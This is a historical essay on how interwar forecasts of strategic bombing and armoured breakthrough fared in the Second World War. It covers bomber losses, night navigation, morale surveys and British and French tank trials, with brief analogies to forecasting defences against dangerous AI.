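The Germans sent fighters to escort their bombers over Britain in the summer of 1940. They lost 1,733 aircraft between 10 July and 31 October, according to their own records, while Fighter Command lost 915 fighters. The British believed at the time that they had destroyed 2,698 German aircraft, which is a reason to distrust the umpires' guesses in the exercises. Many German bombers reached their targets, including London, but the losses were too heavy to sustain, and by October the Germans were bombing mainly at night.

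The Americans thought the B-17, with more guns and a higher ceiling, would do better. On 17 August 1943 they sent 376 of them to Schweinfurt and Regensburg, deep inside Germany and beyond the range of their escorts, and lost 60 (16%). On 14 October they sent 291 to Schweinfurt and again lost 60 (21%). They then stopped raiding that deep without escorts.

Most of the bombers got through on both days. But an American crew had to fly 25 missions before going home. If each mission carries the same risk, 28% of crews would finish at a loss rate of 5% (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28), about one in a hundred at 16%, and about three in a thousand at 21%. An air force could ignore losses of 5% if it expected to win in a few days, but not if it had to keep bombing for years. "The bomber will always get through" was a much better guide to a single raid than to a campaign. How much these losses helped the defender depended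 on whether a knock-out blow was possible.

### Bombing by night

At first darkness protected bombers almost completely. During the attack on Coventry in November 1940 the defenders flew 123 fighter sorties, according to an official despatch in The Gazette, and shot down hardly any raiders. A controller could bring a fighter to within a few miles of a bomber. By day the pilot could usually see the bomber from there, but on a dark night he might see only a few hundred yards. Watson-Watt had predicted in a paper for Tizard's committee in February 1936 that successful detection by day would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud, and his team began work on a radar set small enough to fit in a fighter. By the spring of 1941 night fighters with these sets were shooting down German bombers in useful numbers.

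Darkness also hid the target. In the summer of 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, examined more than 600 photographs that British night bombers had taken in June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target, only one in three came within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon. About a third of the aircraft sent out did not claim to have attacked, so only about two in nine of the whole force came within five miles.

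A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, about a thousand times the area Douhet had expected a squadron to cover evenly with bombs. An earlier British plan had assumed that half the bombers would find their targets, with an average error of no more than 300 yards.

Bomber Command disputed Butt's figures. Its officers pointed out that the weather had been unusually bad and that he had sampled only about a tenth of the flights. One suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, although Arthur Harris, who later led the command, thought the best crews got them. These objections might justify doubling Butt's success rate, but more than half of the force would still not have come within five miles of its targets. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, thought the figures might be wrong but still called night navigation perhaps the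 greatest operational problem he faced.

Baldwin had considered only whether fighters would stop the bombers. British and German fighters each forced the other side's bombers to attack at night, when they were less accurate, so a defence could make bombing less effective without shooting down many aircraft.

### How the bombers got through again

New equipment gradually solved the problem that Butt had found. From March 1942 British navigators could fix their position with Gee, which compared the arrival times of radio pulses from several ground stations. Oboe followed in December, using two stations in England to measure their distance from an aircraft and signal when to release its load. The error was often only a few hundred yards, though the curve of the earth limited Oboe's range. In January 1943 the bombers began to carry H2S, a radar that gave a rough picture of the ground below. Specialist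 crews used these aids to mark the target with coloured flares for the other bombers.

In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg blinded the German defence by dropping bundles of metal foil that filled its radar screens with false echoes. The Germans responded with new radar sets and looser control of their fighters, and on the night of 30 March 1944 the British lost 95 of the 795 bombers they sent to Nuremberg.

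Bombers flying by day needed fighters that could stay with them all the way. In 1941 Portal told Churchill that a long-range fighter could never hold its own against a short-range one, because he thought the extra range would reduce its performance too much. Churchill replied that this closed many doors. The American P-51 Mustang, with a British-designed engine and fuel tanks that the pilot could drop before a fight, proved Portal wrong. It began escorting bombers in December 1943 and reached Berlin the following March.

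On 24 February 1944 the Americans sent 266 bombers back to Schweinfurt with escorts and lost 11, or 4%, compared with 21% in October. The comparison somewhat overstates the escorts' effect, because German fighters concentrated that day on another force, which lost 33 bombers on a raid against Gotha. Still, the escorts went on to destroy so many German fighters and experienced pilots that by summer the Allies controlled the air over Germany during the day.

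### Countermeasures that nobody can name

A specialist could have foreseen radar in 1932. A German engineer, Christian Hülsmeyer, had patented a device that detected ships by radio echo in 1904, and American naval researchers noticed in 1930 that aircraft reflected radio waves. Germany and the United States both had working sets by 1939, although *Radar Saves The Day* claims that no nation except Britain recognised radar's possibilities between the wars. In Britain, less than two months passed between Wimperis's question and the test at Daventry, so the main obstacle seems to have been that nobody had put the problem to the right person.

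Baldwin could hardly have known about radio echoes, but he could have said that a countermeasure would have to give earlier warning, and asked how likely someone was to find one before the next war. Instead he expected only the attacker to benefit from science. If a treaty limited the size of aircraft, he said, scientists would work on making a bomb the size of a walnut with the power of a large one. Others thought the same way. *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939* (Overy, 1992) quotes an early prediction that "neither science nor invention" could prevent air attack. To support a claim about every future invention, a forecaster needs something like a law of physics, and Baldwin had only a calculation about fighters searching without information.

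A forecaster should allow for countermeasures he cannot name, though this need not change the forecast very much. Suppose someone in 1932 gave the bombers a 95% chance of getting through and each of the other four steps in Douhet's forecast an 80% chance. All five steps together then have a 39% chance of happening. Cutting the 95% to 70%, to allow for an unknown defence, lowers the total to 29%. A government would still have to prepare for a danger that likely.

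How much a forecast should allow for defences that don't exist yet depends on how much time there is, who is looking for them and whether they can learn from failure. Britain had seven years between Baldwin's speech and the war, a government willing to pay for research, and exercises that exposed weaknesses without killing anyone. If the attack had come in 1933, Britain would have relied on sound mirrors to detect the bombers. People who expect society to find defences against dangerous AI systems need to argue that similar conditions hold.

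There are two good objections to relying on unknown countermeasures. First, people may find them only because they are afraid of having none. Rowe raised the alarm because he thought existing methods would fail, and he might not have if he had trusted that an answer would turn up. Second, unknown inventions help attackers too. Oboe and strips of foil, which were as unforeseen in 1932 as radar, each weakened a defence that had been working.

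Even a countermeasure that people have already identified may arrive too late. In a defence review in the late 1950s, the British government decided that Soviet nuclear missiles had made air defence largely irrelevant and that guided weapons would soon replace the fighter. According to Jordan's *Invented and Predicted Futures*, the government began to have doubts within months. Missiles were not the only threat, and the guided weapons were many years from doing what the planners had expected.

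## From damage to surrender: morale and industrial collapse

Interwar airmen had two theories of how the deaths and damage from bombing would make a government surrender. In one, terrified civilians would force it to make peace. In the other, bombers would shut down a few vital industries, causing the rest of the economy to fail.

### Two theories of collapse

In Douhet's forecast, the purest form of the terror theory, panic and disorder make a government ask for terms while its army is still intact. Trenchard, who put the ratio of bombing's psychological to material effects at 20 to 1, also expected the bombing of industry to be decisive through its effect on workers' morale.

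Kudrycz's *A Practical Prophet?* explains why this seemed plausible after 1918. German raids had distressed British civilians but had hardly caused a social collapse. Allied inspectors in Germany thought bombing had achieved more than the physical damage suggested. People had also come to believe that Germany lost the war because its society broke down.

Germany's collapse in 1918 was the best argument that bombing civilians could force a surrender. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) describes how malnutrition and strikes spread that year until morale crumbled and revolution broke out, and how Germans put much of the blame on the Allied blockade. Civilian suffering had helped to end a war. But the hunger had built up over four years, and by the time of the revolution the German army had been retreating for three months. Douhet expected bombs to cause a similar collapse within days,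 in a country whose army had not yet fought.

Some airmen had doubts. John Slessor, who lectured at the British army's staff college in the early 1930s, accepted that bombing might have a great effect on morale in some circumstances. According to Kudrycz, he thought the effect too hard to estimate and preferred to use bombing to cut industrial output and the enemy army's supplies.

Instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School worked out the industrial theory, which one of them called the "industrial web". A modern economy, they reasoned, depends on a few products and services that nearly every factory uses, such as fuel, electricity and transport. An attacker who destroys those can leave most factories alone, because the shortages will spread until the army runs out of weapons. During the war, American planners borrowed a more exact version from the economist Wassily Leontief, who had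 studied how much each industry buys from the others. Harrison and Voth report that the planners looked for goods that went into many weapons, and that ball bearings and synthetic oil became the standard examples. If every tank needs a hundred bearings, halving the supply of bearings halves the output of tanks. This holds only if the tank factories cannot use something else and their stocks run out before anyone repairs the bearing plant.

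The morale and industrial theories overlapped. From Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle* describes 1936 lectures in which two instructors, Harold George and Haywood Hansell, proposed destroying vital points to cause "moral collapse". Hansell argued that a nation's will to resist lay in the mass of its people. Their school struggled to connect such effects with political results. An industrial theory that relies on moral collapse has the same difficulty as Douhet's, but one that aims to leave an army without fuel doesn't depend on how civilians react.

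### What the morale forecast rested on

Titmuss went through many thousands of interwar government papers, and in *The Expected Consequences* he writes that he found hardly a hint that the fear of a collapse in morale rested on much besides "instinctive opinion". The main exception was the evidence of the crowds that had sheltered in London's Underground in 1917–18. Railways and some industries had also reported on how raids, and rumours of raids, affected their workers. From this the committee of 1924 concluded that the moral effect of air attack would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. It thought chaos was most likely to start with the collapse of the people who ran vital public services.

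The crowds were weak evidence of panic. As many as 300,000 people went underground to escape perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft, which looks like an overreaction. But hardly anyone had yet thought about air-raid precautions or evacuation, and Titmuss asks whether a nightly walk to the Tube was a sign of panic in those conditions. Going to the safest place within reach is sensible. Doctors' reports from the time are inconclusive. According to *When war came home*, a history of air-raid shock, most doctors denied mass panic or mental breakdown, but the government was censoring news of the raids to keep the public calm.

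Officials planned for panic anyway. In 1931 a committee on evacuation saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" from London, and suggested a police cordon around the city. In 1937 London's police commissioner wanted 17,000 regular soldiers, in addition to 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and keep order at stations. The War Office told its generals that they might have to deal with hungry crowds rushing the soup kitchens. In March 1939 the Ministry of Health asked the India Office to suggest someone experienced in the "management" of large masses of people, and hired a retired inspector-general of police.

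Military planners seldom worried that soldiers would panic in large numbers, because soldiers had training and officers, but many officials assumed almost automatically that civilians would. Titmuss wonders whether the experts were too remote from ordinary people. He does not accuse them of class prejudice, but it is easy to suspect, because one ministry looked to the India Office for help with Londoners. Prejudice would not have made the forecast false, but it might explain why so few people asked for better evidence.

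Psychiatrists were gloomier than the officials. In October 1938, eighteen psychiatrists from London's teaching hospitals and clinics sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculates that, given the government's estimates of killed and wounded, this meant 3–4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. The ratio was a guess, and the government's casualty estimates were several times too high. The report also recommended a large new service of clinics, camps and mobile teams, which the psychiatrists' own profession would have staffed.

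In May 1939 the ministry received better evidence from Mira, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona. He had seen no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses during the civil war, and hysteria and severe anxiety had been very rare. He did report an increase in the number of people hurt by wild and careless driving.

### From a frightened person to a change of policy

Even if the forecasts of panic had been correct, the terror theory would still have lacked an account of how panic leads to surrender. People who have spent the night under bombs may well want the war to end. To bring that about, enough of them have to strike, demonstrate, vote or refuse orders at about the same time, and the police have to fail to stop them. The people in power then have to decide that peace is less dangerous to them than more war, and the enemy has to offer terms they can accept.

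Fear can have other effects at any of these points. A family that has lost its house needs food, money and shelter, and in wartime it will probably have to get them from the government it is predicted to overthrow. People may also direct their anger at the enemy, or become too exhausted to care about politics.

Douhet wrote as though, once people were afraid, the remaining steps to surrender would follow. British civil servants had a better excuse for not examining those steps, because they had to feed and house the people who fled whether or not the flight led to surrender. Some reassuring forecasts about AI depend on a similar sequence, in which a frightening accident makes the public demand controls and governments then impose them.

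### British cities, 1940–41

When the bombing came, Londoners went underground again. But even at the peak, in late September 1940, only about 177,000 spent the night in Tube stations. That was well below the highest figure for 1918, although the raids in 1940 were much heavier. Tens of thousands of people left Plymouth and other badly hit cities in the evenings to sleep in the countryside, and many came back for work in the morning. The predicted millions of psychiatric patients did not appear, and no popular movement for peace emerged that could threaten the government.

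Titmuss reasonably cautions that events might not have refuted officials' worries so emphatically if the attack had come as early and been as devastating as they feared.

Researchers also studied fear during the war. *War on fear* (Burney, 2012) follows the work of Solly Zuckerman, an Oxford anatomist who studied the effects of bombing for the Ministry of Home Security. In 1942 Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal completed a survey of Hull and Birmingham that found no panic in either city. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had just used the same research to argue for bombing German houses. He said that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than losing friends or even relatives, and that British bombers could break the Germans' spirit by making about a third of them homeless.

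The morale forecast had therefore failed in Britain, yet it became British policy against Germany. One reason was that it justified the only kind of attack then possible. British bombers suffered ruinous losses by day, and at night, as Harrison and Voth put it, they could hit nothing smaller than a city. *The Road to Total War* (1969), a study for the US Air Force, says that when the Cabinet made civilian morale the "main aim" in 1942, it was in effect approving what the crews were already doing. Harris, who took over Bomber Command that year, told Churchill that razing 30 or 40 of the main German cities would fatally damage morale and production. Kudrycz writes that Harris sometimes said no invasion would be necessary and sometimes said the armies would have a "walk-in".

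### What bombing did to German morale

The best evidence on the terror theory comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a large team of civilians and soldiers that President Roosevelt ordered to study the results of the air war. *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) draws on the team's interviews with 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns in June and July 1945. Some of the towns had never been bombed, and one had been hit with more than 47,000 tons of bombs. Interviewers used two sets of questions. One asked people who had been bombed directly about the raids. The other, used in bombed and unbombed towns alike, asked about the war in general and hardly mentioned bombing until the end, to avoid prompting complaints about it. The team also analysed 2,200 captured letters and read the secret reports on morale that German officials had written for one another.

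Bombing clearly lowered morale. Psychologists and social scientists who read 500 of the interviews in full judged that the share of Germans with high morale fell from 32% at the start of the war to 6% at the end, while the share with low morale rose from 17% to 78%. Bombing seemed to have affected about a third of Germans more than anything else. When asked what had been hardest for civilians, 91% named bombing, as did 88% of people in towns that had not been bombed.

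These results also count against the popular, reassuring belief that bombing stiffens resistance. The readers found a temporary rise in morale in 2% of the 500 interviews and a permanent rise in none. Some people were angry with the Allies, but their anger tended to shift to the Nazi leaders or fade into apathy.

The Survey then compared towns by the weight of bombs they had received.

| Average weight of bombs per town | Believed that leaders wanted the best for the people | Said that news of raids elsewhere weakened their will to go on | Listened to Allied radio |
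|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 71% | 27% |
| 500 tons | 52% | 79% | 38% |
| 6,100 tons | 44% | 79% | 35% |
| 30,000 tons | 48% | 72% | 36% |

Most of the change in morale came with the first 500 tons of bombs. Sixty times that tonnage made little further difference, and on some questions people in the worst-hit cities seemed steadier than people in towns with moderate damage. Willingness to accept unconditional surrender rose from 51% in unbombed towns to 59% in moderately bombed ones and stayed at 59% in the most heavily bombed. The Survey concluded that light raids on as many places as possible would have lowered morale more than heavy raids on a few. Trenchard had believed this in 1918, but Harris concentrated as many bombers as he could over one city in the shortest possible time.

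The comparison between bombed and unbombed towns has some weaknesses. People with low morale tended to leave the worst-hit cities, so those who remained may have been unusually steady. People in unbombed towns had heard the evacuees' stories and expected to be bombed next, so the gap between bombed and unbombed towns understates the total effect. Germans interviewed by their occupiers weeks after a defeat also had good reason to play down their old loyalties, though this should have affected the overall percentages more than the differences between towns. Morale varied more clearly with personal loss than with tonnage. It was high in 35% of people who had been hurt or had a casualty in the immediate family, and in 59% of those who had suffered no harm to their health, family or property from bombing.

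Low morale affected people's opinions much more than their behaviour. In 1944, workers in unbombed towns reported taking an average of 17 days off, and workers in the most heavily bombed cities reported 24. The raids would have caused some of that difference by damaging homes and transport, even if morale had held. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), in summary reports that first appeared in 1945 and 1946, found that Germans kept working efficiently for as long as they physically could. Physical damage seems to have reduced production more than low morale did, which is the reverse of Trenchard's ratio.

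By the beginning of 1944 three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, but it went on for another sixteen months. One reason was the police. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. The Survey believed that Germans would have voted themselves out of the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. This may be true, but the war did not test it, because no country had both free politics and bombing on the German scale. Britain had a parliament that could replace the government, but Germany dropped less than a twenty-fifth as many bombs on Britain as the Allies dropped on Germany.

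The great raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 offer some support for the terror theory. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler afterwards that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly, and the Survey found some indication that Hitler agreed. Bomber Command went on to destroy one major city after another, but no later raid had the same shock effect. Like Douhet, Speer expected more from bombing than it achieved, even though he had far better information.

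Harrison and Voth argue that German leaders were deeply afraid of undermining civilian morale, and that this fear limited how much they could take from civilians for the war effort. Public opinion could therefore influence the state without a revolt. It reduced the resources available to the armed forces, but this fell far short of making the government sue for peace.

### Ball bearings, oil and railways

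Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings, and the Allies were right to think that German war production depended on bearings. After the first raid, in August 1943, output there fell to 35% of its earlier level. American losses in October then gave the Germans a four-month respite, which they used to disperse the industry under an official with unlimited priority for men and materials. Most of the machine tools still worked, even where factory buildings had collapsed on them. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

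The planners had found a real bottleneck and hit it, but they had assumed the German economy had no spare capacity. Many German factories ran only one shift a day, and few women had joined the workforce. The Survey attributed this to Hitler's expectation of a short war. The historian Richard Overy disagrees and argues that Germany was preparing for a long war and organised its industry badly. Either way, Germany had spare capacity, which it also used to increase aircraft production. In one week of February 1944 the Allies dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft factories, but the German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. Losing planes and experienced pilots in the air harmed it much more.

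Oil is the best case for the industrial theory. Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel in a small number of synthetic plants, which were too large and complicated to disperse. Their output of oil products fell from 316,000 tons a month before the main attacks began in May 1944 to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The air force had to shorten pilot training still further, and early in 1945 the Russians overran 1,200 German tanks on the Vistula that had no petrol.

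The shortages also spread to other industries, much as the instructors had predicted. The oil plants supplied much of the nitrogen and methanol for explosives, and by the end of the war the Germans were packing shells with rock salt to stretch their supply of explosive. The largest synthetic rubber plant closed because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna, the largest of the oil plants.

Repair crews worked as energetically at Leuna as at Schweinfurt, but this time the bombers came back. The plant was partly working again about ten days after the first attack, and by early July it had reached 75% of capacity. The Allies attacked it 22 times in a year and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, about 50% more than on the whole bearing industry. The plant averaged 9% of capacity over that period. The Survey concluded that no single attack permanently shut down an indispensable industry.

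In September 1944 the Allies began heavy attacks on the railways and canals. The German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in a week of mid-August, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March. Coal could no longer leave the Ruhr in any quantity, and nearly everything else ran on coal. The Survey called this "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". Harrison and Voth point out that the choice of target came from a rival to Leontief's approach, which planners used to identify the most important products. The advocates of attacking transport studied how goods moved, and they eventually won over Arthur Tedder, who became deputy to the Allied supreme commander in January 1944.

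American planners had listed electric power, transport and oil among their main targets in August 1941. The Allies never systematically attacked power stations, partly because they believed that Germany could switch current between regions. The Survey found from German records that this belief was wrong, that the power supply was precarious throughout the war, and that losing 45 large plants would have removed almost 40% of capacity. It concluded that an early attack would have had serious effects. That conclusion is also a forecast, and it deserves some caution because the Germans had been unexpectedly good at repairing other targets, although power stations are hard to replace.

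On this evidence, the industrial theory looks much better than the terror theory, but its proponents underestimated the time and effort required. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, compared with 150,700 in the whole of 1943. Harrison and Voth conclude that the German economy cracked only after far more time and effort than anyone had anticipated. In *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (2002), the historian Tami Davis Biddle argues that British and American airmen had built large claims on thin evidence from the First World War and had paid too little attention to whether they could do what they claimed. Overy judges the bombing itself more favourably, stressing that it held German output below what it would otherwise have been and kept at home guns and fighters that the army needed at the front. Neither Douhet nor the instructors had made much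 of this diversion.

Even the collapse of its economy did not make Germany surrender, and Hitler never asked for terms. The Survey estimated that the army would have had to stop fighting within a few months, but Allied troops occupied the country before the full effects of the collapse reached the front.

### Japan in 1945

Japan did surrender before anyone invaded its home islands, with about two million troops still there, so it is the strongest case for the theorists. American bombers burned most of its large cities from March 1945 onwards. The Survey questioned a cross-section of the population after the war and found that the share who expected defeat had risen from 2% in June 1944 to 19% in March 1945 and 68% just before the surrender. More than half of those who had expected defeat gave air attack, not counting the atomic bombs, as the main reason. Almost two-thirds of all those questioned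 said they had reached a point where they personally could not go on.

They went on all the same. Obedience and the police kept people in line, and the Survey thought that most Japanese would have faced death passively if the Emperor had ordered it. The surrender surprised them. Japan's leaders treated public opinion as one consideration among many, which the Survey called "in no sense" controlling. Some of the elite had begun to look for a way out of the war long before the firebombing. In a study finished in February 1944, Rear Admiral Takagi of the navy's general staff concluded that Japan could not win, given its losses of ships and aircraft and its inability to import materials. He mentioned air attack on the home islands only as a future possibility.

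The effects of bombing are also hard to separate from those of the blockade. By July 1945 Japanese industry was producing about 40% of what it had at its peak in 1944. Output had fallen to 27% of its peak in bomb-damaged factories and to 54% even in undamaged ones. Many of the refineries that burned had no oil to refine. The Survey describes an economy that was "being destroyed twice over", first by the loss of imports and then from the air.

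The decision to surrender lay with the six members of Japan's Supreme War Direction Council. In late July, three were ready to accept unconditional surrender and three wanted to hold out for better conditions. They were still split the same way after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August and the Soviet Union entered the war on 9 August. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the Emperor, who decided to surrender.

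The political scientist Robert Pape argues in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that civilian suffering had little to do with Japan's surrender. In his view, bombing coerces a government by ruining its military plans, and almost never by hurting its population. Japan's leaders had hoped to inflict so many casualties on an invading force that the Americans would offer better terms. The blockade and the Soviet attack in Manchuria convinced them that this plan would fail. General Takashima, however, told the Survey that even if the army had repelled an invasion, it could no longer have protected the Japanese people from extermination. His account supports the airmen, though a general had an obvious motive for saying that his army might have repelled an invasion.

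The bombing probably mattered more than Pape allows, since it helped persuade Japan's leaders that they could not protect the country. But the blockade and a string of defeats also influenced this small group, and no public protest forced them to surrender. The Survey went further and gave its opinion that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or even the prospect of an invasion. This is hard to reconcile with its own account of the council, where half the members still wanted to hold out after the atomic bombing had begun and the Soviets had attacked.

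## Armoured breakthrough: which versions of the forecast held

The tank's advocates, like the airmen, expected to win by causing a collapse, but they planned to attack an army's headquarters and supplies instead of a country's civilians. They disagreed about what kind of force could do this, and some of the forces they proposed did badly when armies tried them.

### The race to the rear

Fuller set out the idea in May 1918 in "Plan 1919", his proposal for the next year's campaign. Slow, heavy tanks would break through the German trench line. A faster type, the Medium D, would then drive through the gap at up to 20 miles an hour to attack the enemy's headquarters directly. Fuller called this a "pistol shot to the brain".

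The plan depended on tanks reaching the enemy's headquarters before its staff could move and send reserves to close the gap. If a headquarters stands 15 miles behind the front, infantry who break through and march at two miles an hour need seven and a half hours to reach it, even unopposed, and by then the staff can have done both. Tanks travelling at 20 miles an hour need 45 minutes. If they arrive in time, the troops still holding the front stop receiving orders, ammunition and food. The defender may have plenty of reserves left, but their commander is working from a map that is hours out of date. The history site Weapons and Warfare quotes Fuller's view that attacking an army's nerves was "more profitable than battering to pieces the bodies of its men".

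This forecast has the same five steps as Douhet's, but its response step was easier to reason about. Fuller needed to know how fast staff officers could find out what was happening and move troops along roads, which can be roughly estimated, whereas Douhet needed to know how millions of civilians would behave. Fuller's forecast was weakest on capability, because few of the tanks at Amiens had lasted four days, and the Medium D had the usual problems of a new machine and might not have been ready for 1919.

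The novelist H. G. Wells greatly overestimated how large and powerful tanks would become. In January 1917, when tanks by his account weighed under 20 tons, he forecast that they would grow to "hundreds or thousands of tons", with engines of scores of thousands of horsepower. He thought only a world agreement could prevent this. Sunday Magazine's *Prophesies Bigger 'Tanks'* gives 207 tons for the heaviest tank ever built, the German Maus of 1944. It generously counts today's 1,500-horsepower American tanks in Wells's favour, although his figure was more than ten times higher. Wells extrapolated one feature of the tank, its size, without asking what an army would do with the extra weight. The French SOMUA S-35, probably the best tank on the battlefield in May 1940, weighed 19.5 tons.

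### Rival designs

Soldiers who agreed about the race to the rear disagreed about who should run it.

| Version | Striking force | Role of infantry and artillery |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller and Liddell Hart, 1920s | A small professional army of fast tanks | Follow behind and hold the ground |
| British tank brigades, 1930s | Light and medium tanks | Separate units that help in particular operations |
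| De Gaulle, 1934 | 100,000 professionals in very large tank divisions | Motorised infantry mops up |
| German armoured divisions, from 1935 | Tanks concentrated in a few divisions of a mass army | Fight beside the tanks in the same division |
| Soviet deep operations, 1936 | Mobile groups within a mass army | Break the front so that the mobile groups can pass |

*The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) quotes some of the boldest British claims. Fuller wrote that battles would begin with a fight for "tank supremacy", which the infantry, artillery and cavalry would watch as "interested spectators". In a prize essay, he wrote that one division of his new army would be worth four or more existing divisions in a great war, and almost any number in a small one. Liddell Hart thought the tank would "swallow" the infantryman, the field artilleryman and the engineer. Both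 men left some room for supporting troops, but mostly behind the fighting. Some historians credit Liddell Hart with wanting a large role for mechanised infantry, though in 1928 he would accept no more than a company of "land-marines" for stalking and silent penetration.

In 1919 Jean-Baptiste Estienne, the general who had commanded France's wartime tanks, produced one of the earliest and best designs for an armoured force. He wanted infantry and artillery to accompany the tanks in armoured, tracked vehicles, with armoured recovery teams in support. They would attack together on a narrow front while aircraft bombed ahead of them. A year later he proposed a force of 100,000 men, 4,000 tanks and 8,000 other vehicles, which French politicians found too aggressive. Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, based a 1934 book on Estienne's work but favoured a force made up more heavily of tanks.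 His call for a professional army alarmed a republic that relied on citizen soldiers, because such an army might start a war or support a coup.

Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, describes how Hans von Seeckt, the head of the German army, set up 57 committees to study the First World War and asked them, among other things, which new problems still had no solution. The Treaty of Versailles banned German tanks, so officers worked out methods with mock-ups and, in secret, in the Soviet Union. By 1929 Guderian had concluded that tanks would achieve little unless the infantry, artillery and engineers could keep up with them. He wanted a radio in every armoured vehicle, and anti-tank guns inside the division to ambush enemy tanks that chased his own. The armoured division of 1935 had 561 tanks, too many for its infantry, and war showed that even later versions had this flaw.

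Under the Soviet field regulations of 1936, artillery would suppress the defender's anti-tank guns while tanks advanced a few metres ahead of the infantry. "Mobile groups" of tanks, cavalry or both would then go through the resulting gap. Aircraft, long-range guns and parachute troops would attack the enemy's rear at the same time, so that no part of his army could help another.

### The British trials

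In 1927 the British army assembled the world's first fully mechanised combat brigade, the Experimental Mechanised Force. It had light tanks to scout, medium tanks to attack, a machine-gun battalion, five batteries of artillery and a company of engineers. Some vehicles ran on tracks and others on wheels, and they could keep together only at very low speed.

In the last exercise of the season, the mechanised force faced an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry. It had to capture some high ground, but the infantry marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division, with some tanks, armoured cars and extra artillery, held the armoured force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate.

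This was poor evidence either way. John Burnett-Stuart, the general who directed the manoeuvres, said he had planned the 1928 exercises to show the force's limitations. George Milne, the head of the army, admitted he had lacked the money to do what he intended. Into the early 1930s, one experimental medium tank could cost more than the annual budget for tank experiments.

Milne nonetheless told the force that he was "perfectly certain that we are working on absolutely the right lines". Liddell Hart wrote that the 1928 exercises had only shown what reasoning, "the cheapest form of experiment", had already made obvious. He thought armoured and unarmoured vehicles did not work well together, so the army needed a force made up almost entirely of tanks. He was right about the vehicles he had watched, but he could equally have concluded that the infantry and artillery needed better vehicles, as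 Estienne had in 1919.

The last real chance to change course came in 1934. George Lindsay, a tank officer who by then favoured a division of all arms, took command of a force that combined the army's one tank brigade with an infantry brigade and mechanised artillery. He had three days to get through an infantry division's lines and destroy its supply and command centres. The defenders used motorised troops to get behind him, blocked his retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and won. Quarrels between commanders, a lack of training and the umpires' restrictions had helped to wreck the exercise, but the Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay, who lost his influence. His all-arms division was the better design, but the exercise had discredited it, and the army turned to the ideas of the tank brigade's commander, Percy Hobart, who wanted tanks to operate on their own.

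The army had also heard the main objection. Victor Germains, a military writer, argued in 1927 and 1928 that enemy guns would stop unsupported tanks and that tanks broke down too often. The *Army Quarterly* dismissed this as "theoretical rather than practical", although German gunners had destroyed many British tanks in 1918. When umpires ruled that anti-tank guns had stopped an attack, Liddell Hart complained that the flags representing those guns cost almost nothing, while real guns were too expensive to put everywhere. He also expected smaller armies with open flanks that tanks could drive around. Both forecasts failed in 1940, when armies were huge and had large numbers of anti-tank guns. By then the British armoured division had only one infantry battalion, compared with the later wartime standard of four.

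### The French trials

The French made the opposite mistake and tied their tanks too closely to the infantry. Tests at the Mailly training ground in September 1932 produced unfavourable reports on large tank units. The army held further trials and exercises in 1937 and 1938. According to Bonal's *Les Divisions Cuirassées*, the army first discussed armoured divisions in those years.

A study group under a General Martin wrote the manual for such a division, which came out in February 1939. According to Weapons and Warfare, the manual had tanks advance in two waves, in bounds of three to four kilometres, with a higher headquarters controlling most of their artillery support. Their main purpose was to help an infantry corps or army move forward, which French tank battalions already did on a smaller scale.

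French generals also wanted to equip the whole division with the heavy B tank, which factories produced very slowly. At the beginning of 1939 they had 107 of these and 979 newer light tanks, most of them for infantry support. They could have built armoured divisions from the light tanks, but Weapons and Warfare reports that they were reluctant to take tanks from the infantry for an untested formation. Nobody could test an armoured division until the army formed one. The French set up their first two in January 1940, after the German victory in Poland and four months before Germany attacked France.

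The French cavalry had meanwhile built a much better force. From the mid-1930s, its "light mechanised divisions" combined reconnaissance units, tanks, infantry in trucks and towed artillery, a mixture very like the German one. The army mainly gave them the traditional cavalry jobs of scouting and screening. Weapons and Warfare reports that French tank officers at a conference in Verdun in August 1939 predicted that German armoured divisions, grouped in a corps, would attack by surprise, penetrate the front and exploit the gap to the limit. The prediction was right except that the officers expected the attack to come on a broad front.

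### France, 1940

The French and British expected the main German attack to come through Belgium, as in 1914, and sent most of their mobile divisions there. The main armoured force came through Luxembourg instead. It crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, which cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. French regulations discouraged the use of radio because the enemy might listen in, so orders travelled as slowly as they had in the previous war. France signed an armistice about six weeks after the first attack.

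All of Fuller's steps held. The German tanks were unremarkable, and many carried only machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon. But the Germans had owned them long enough to train with them, and their crews could talk to one another by radio.

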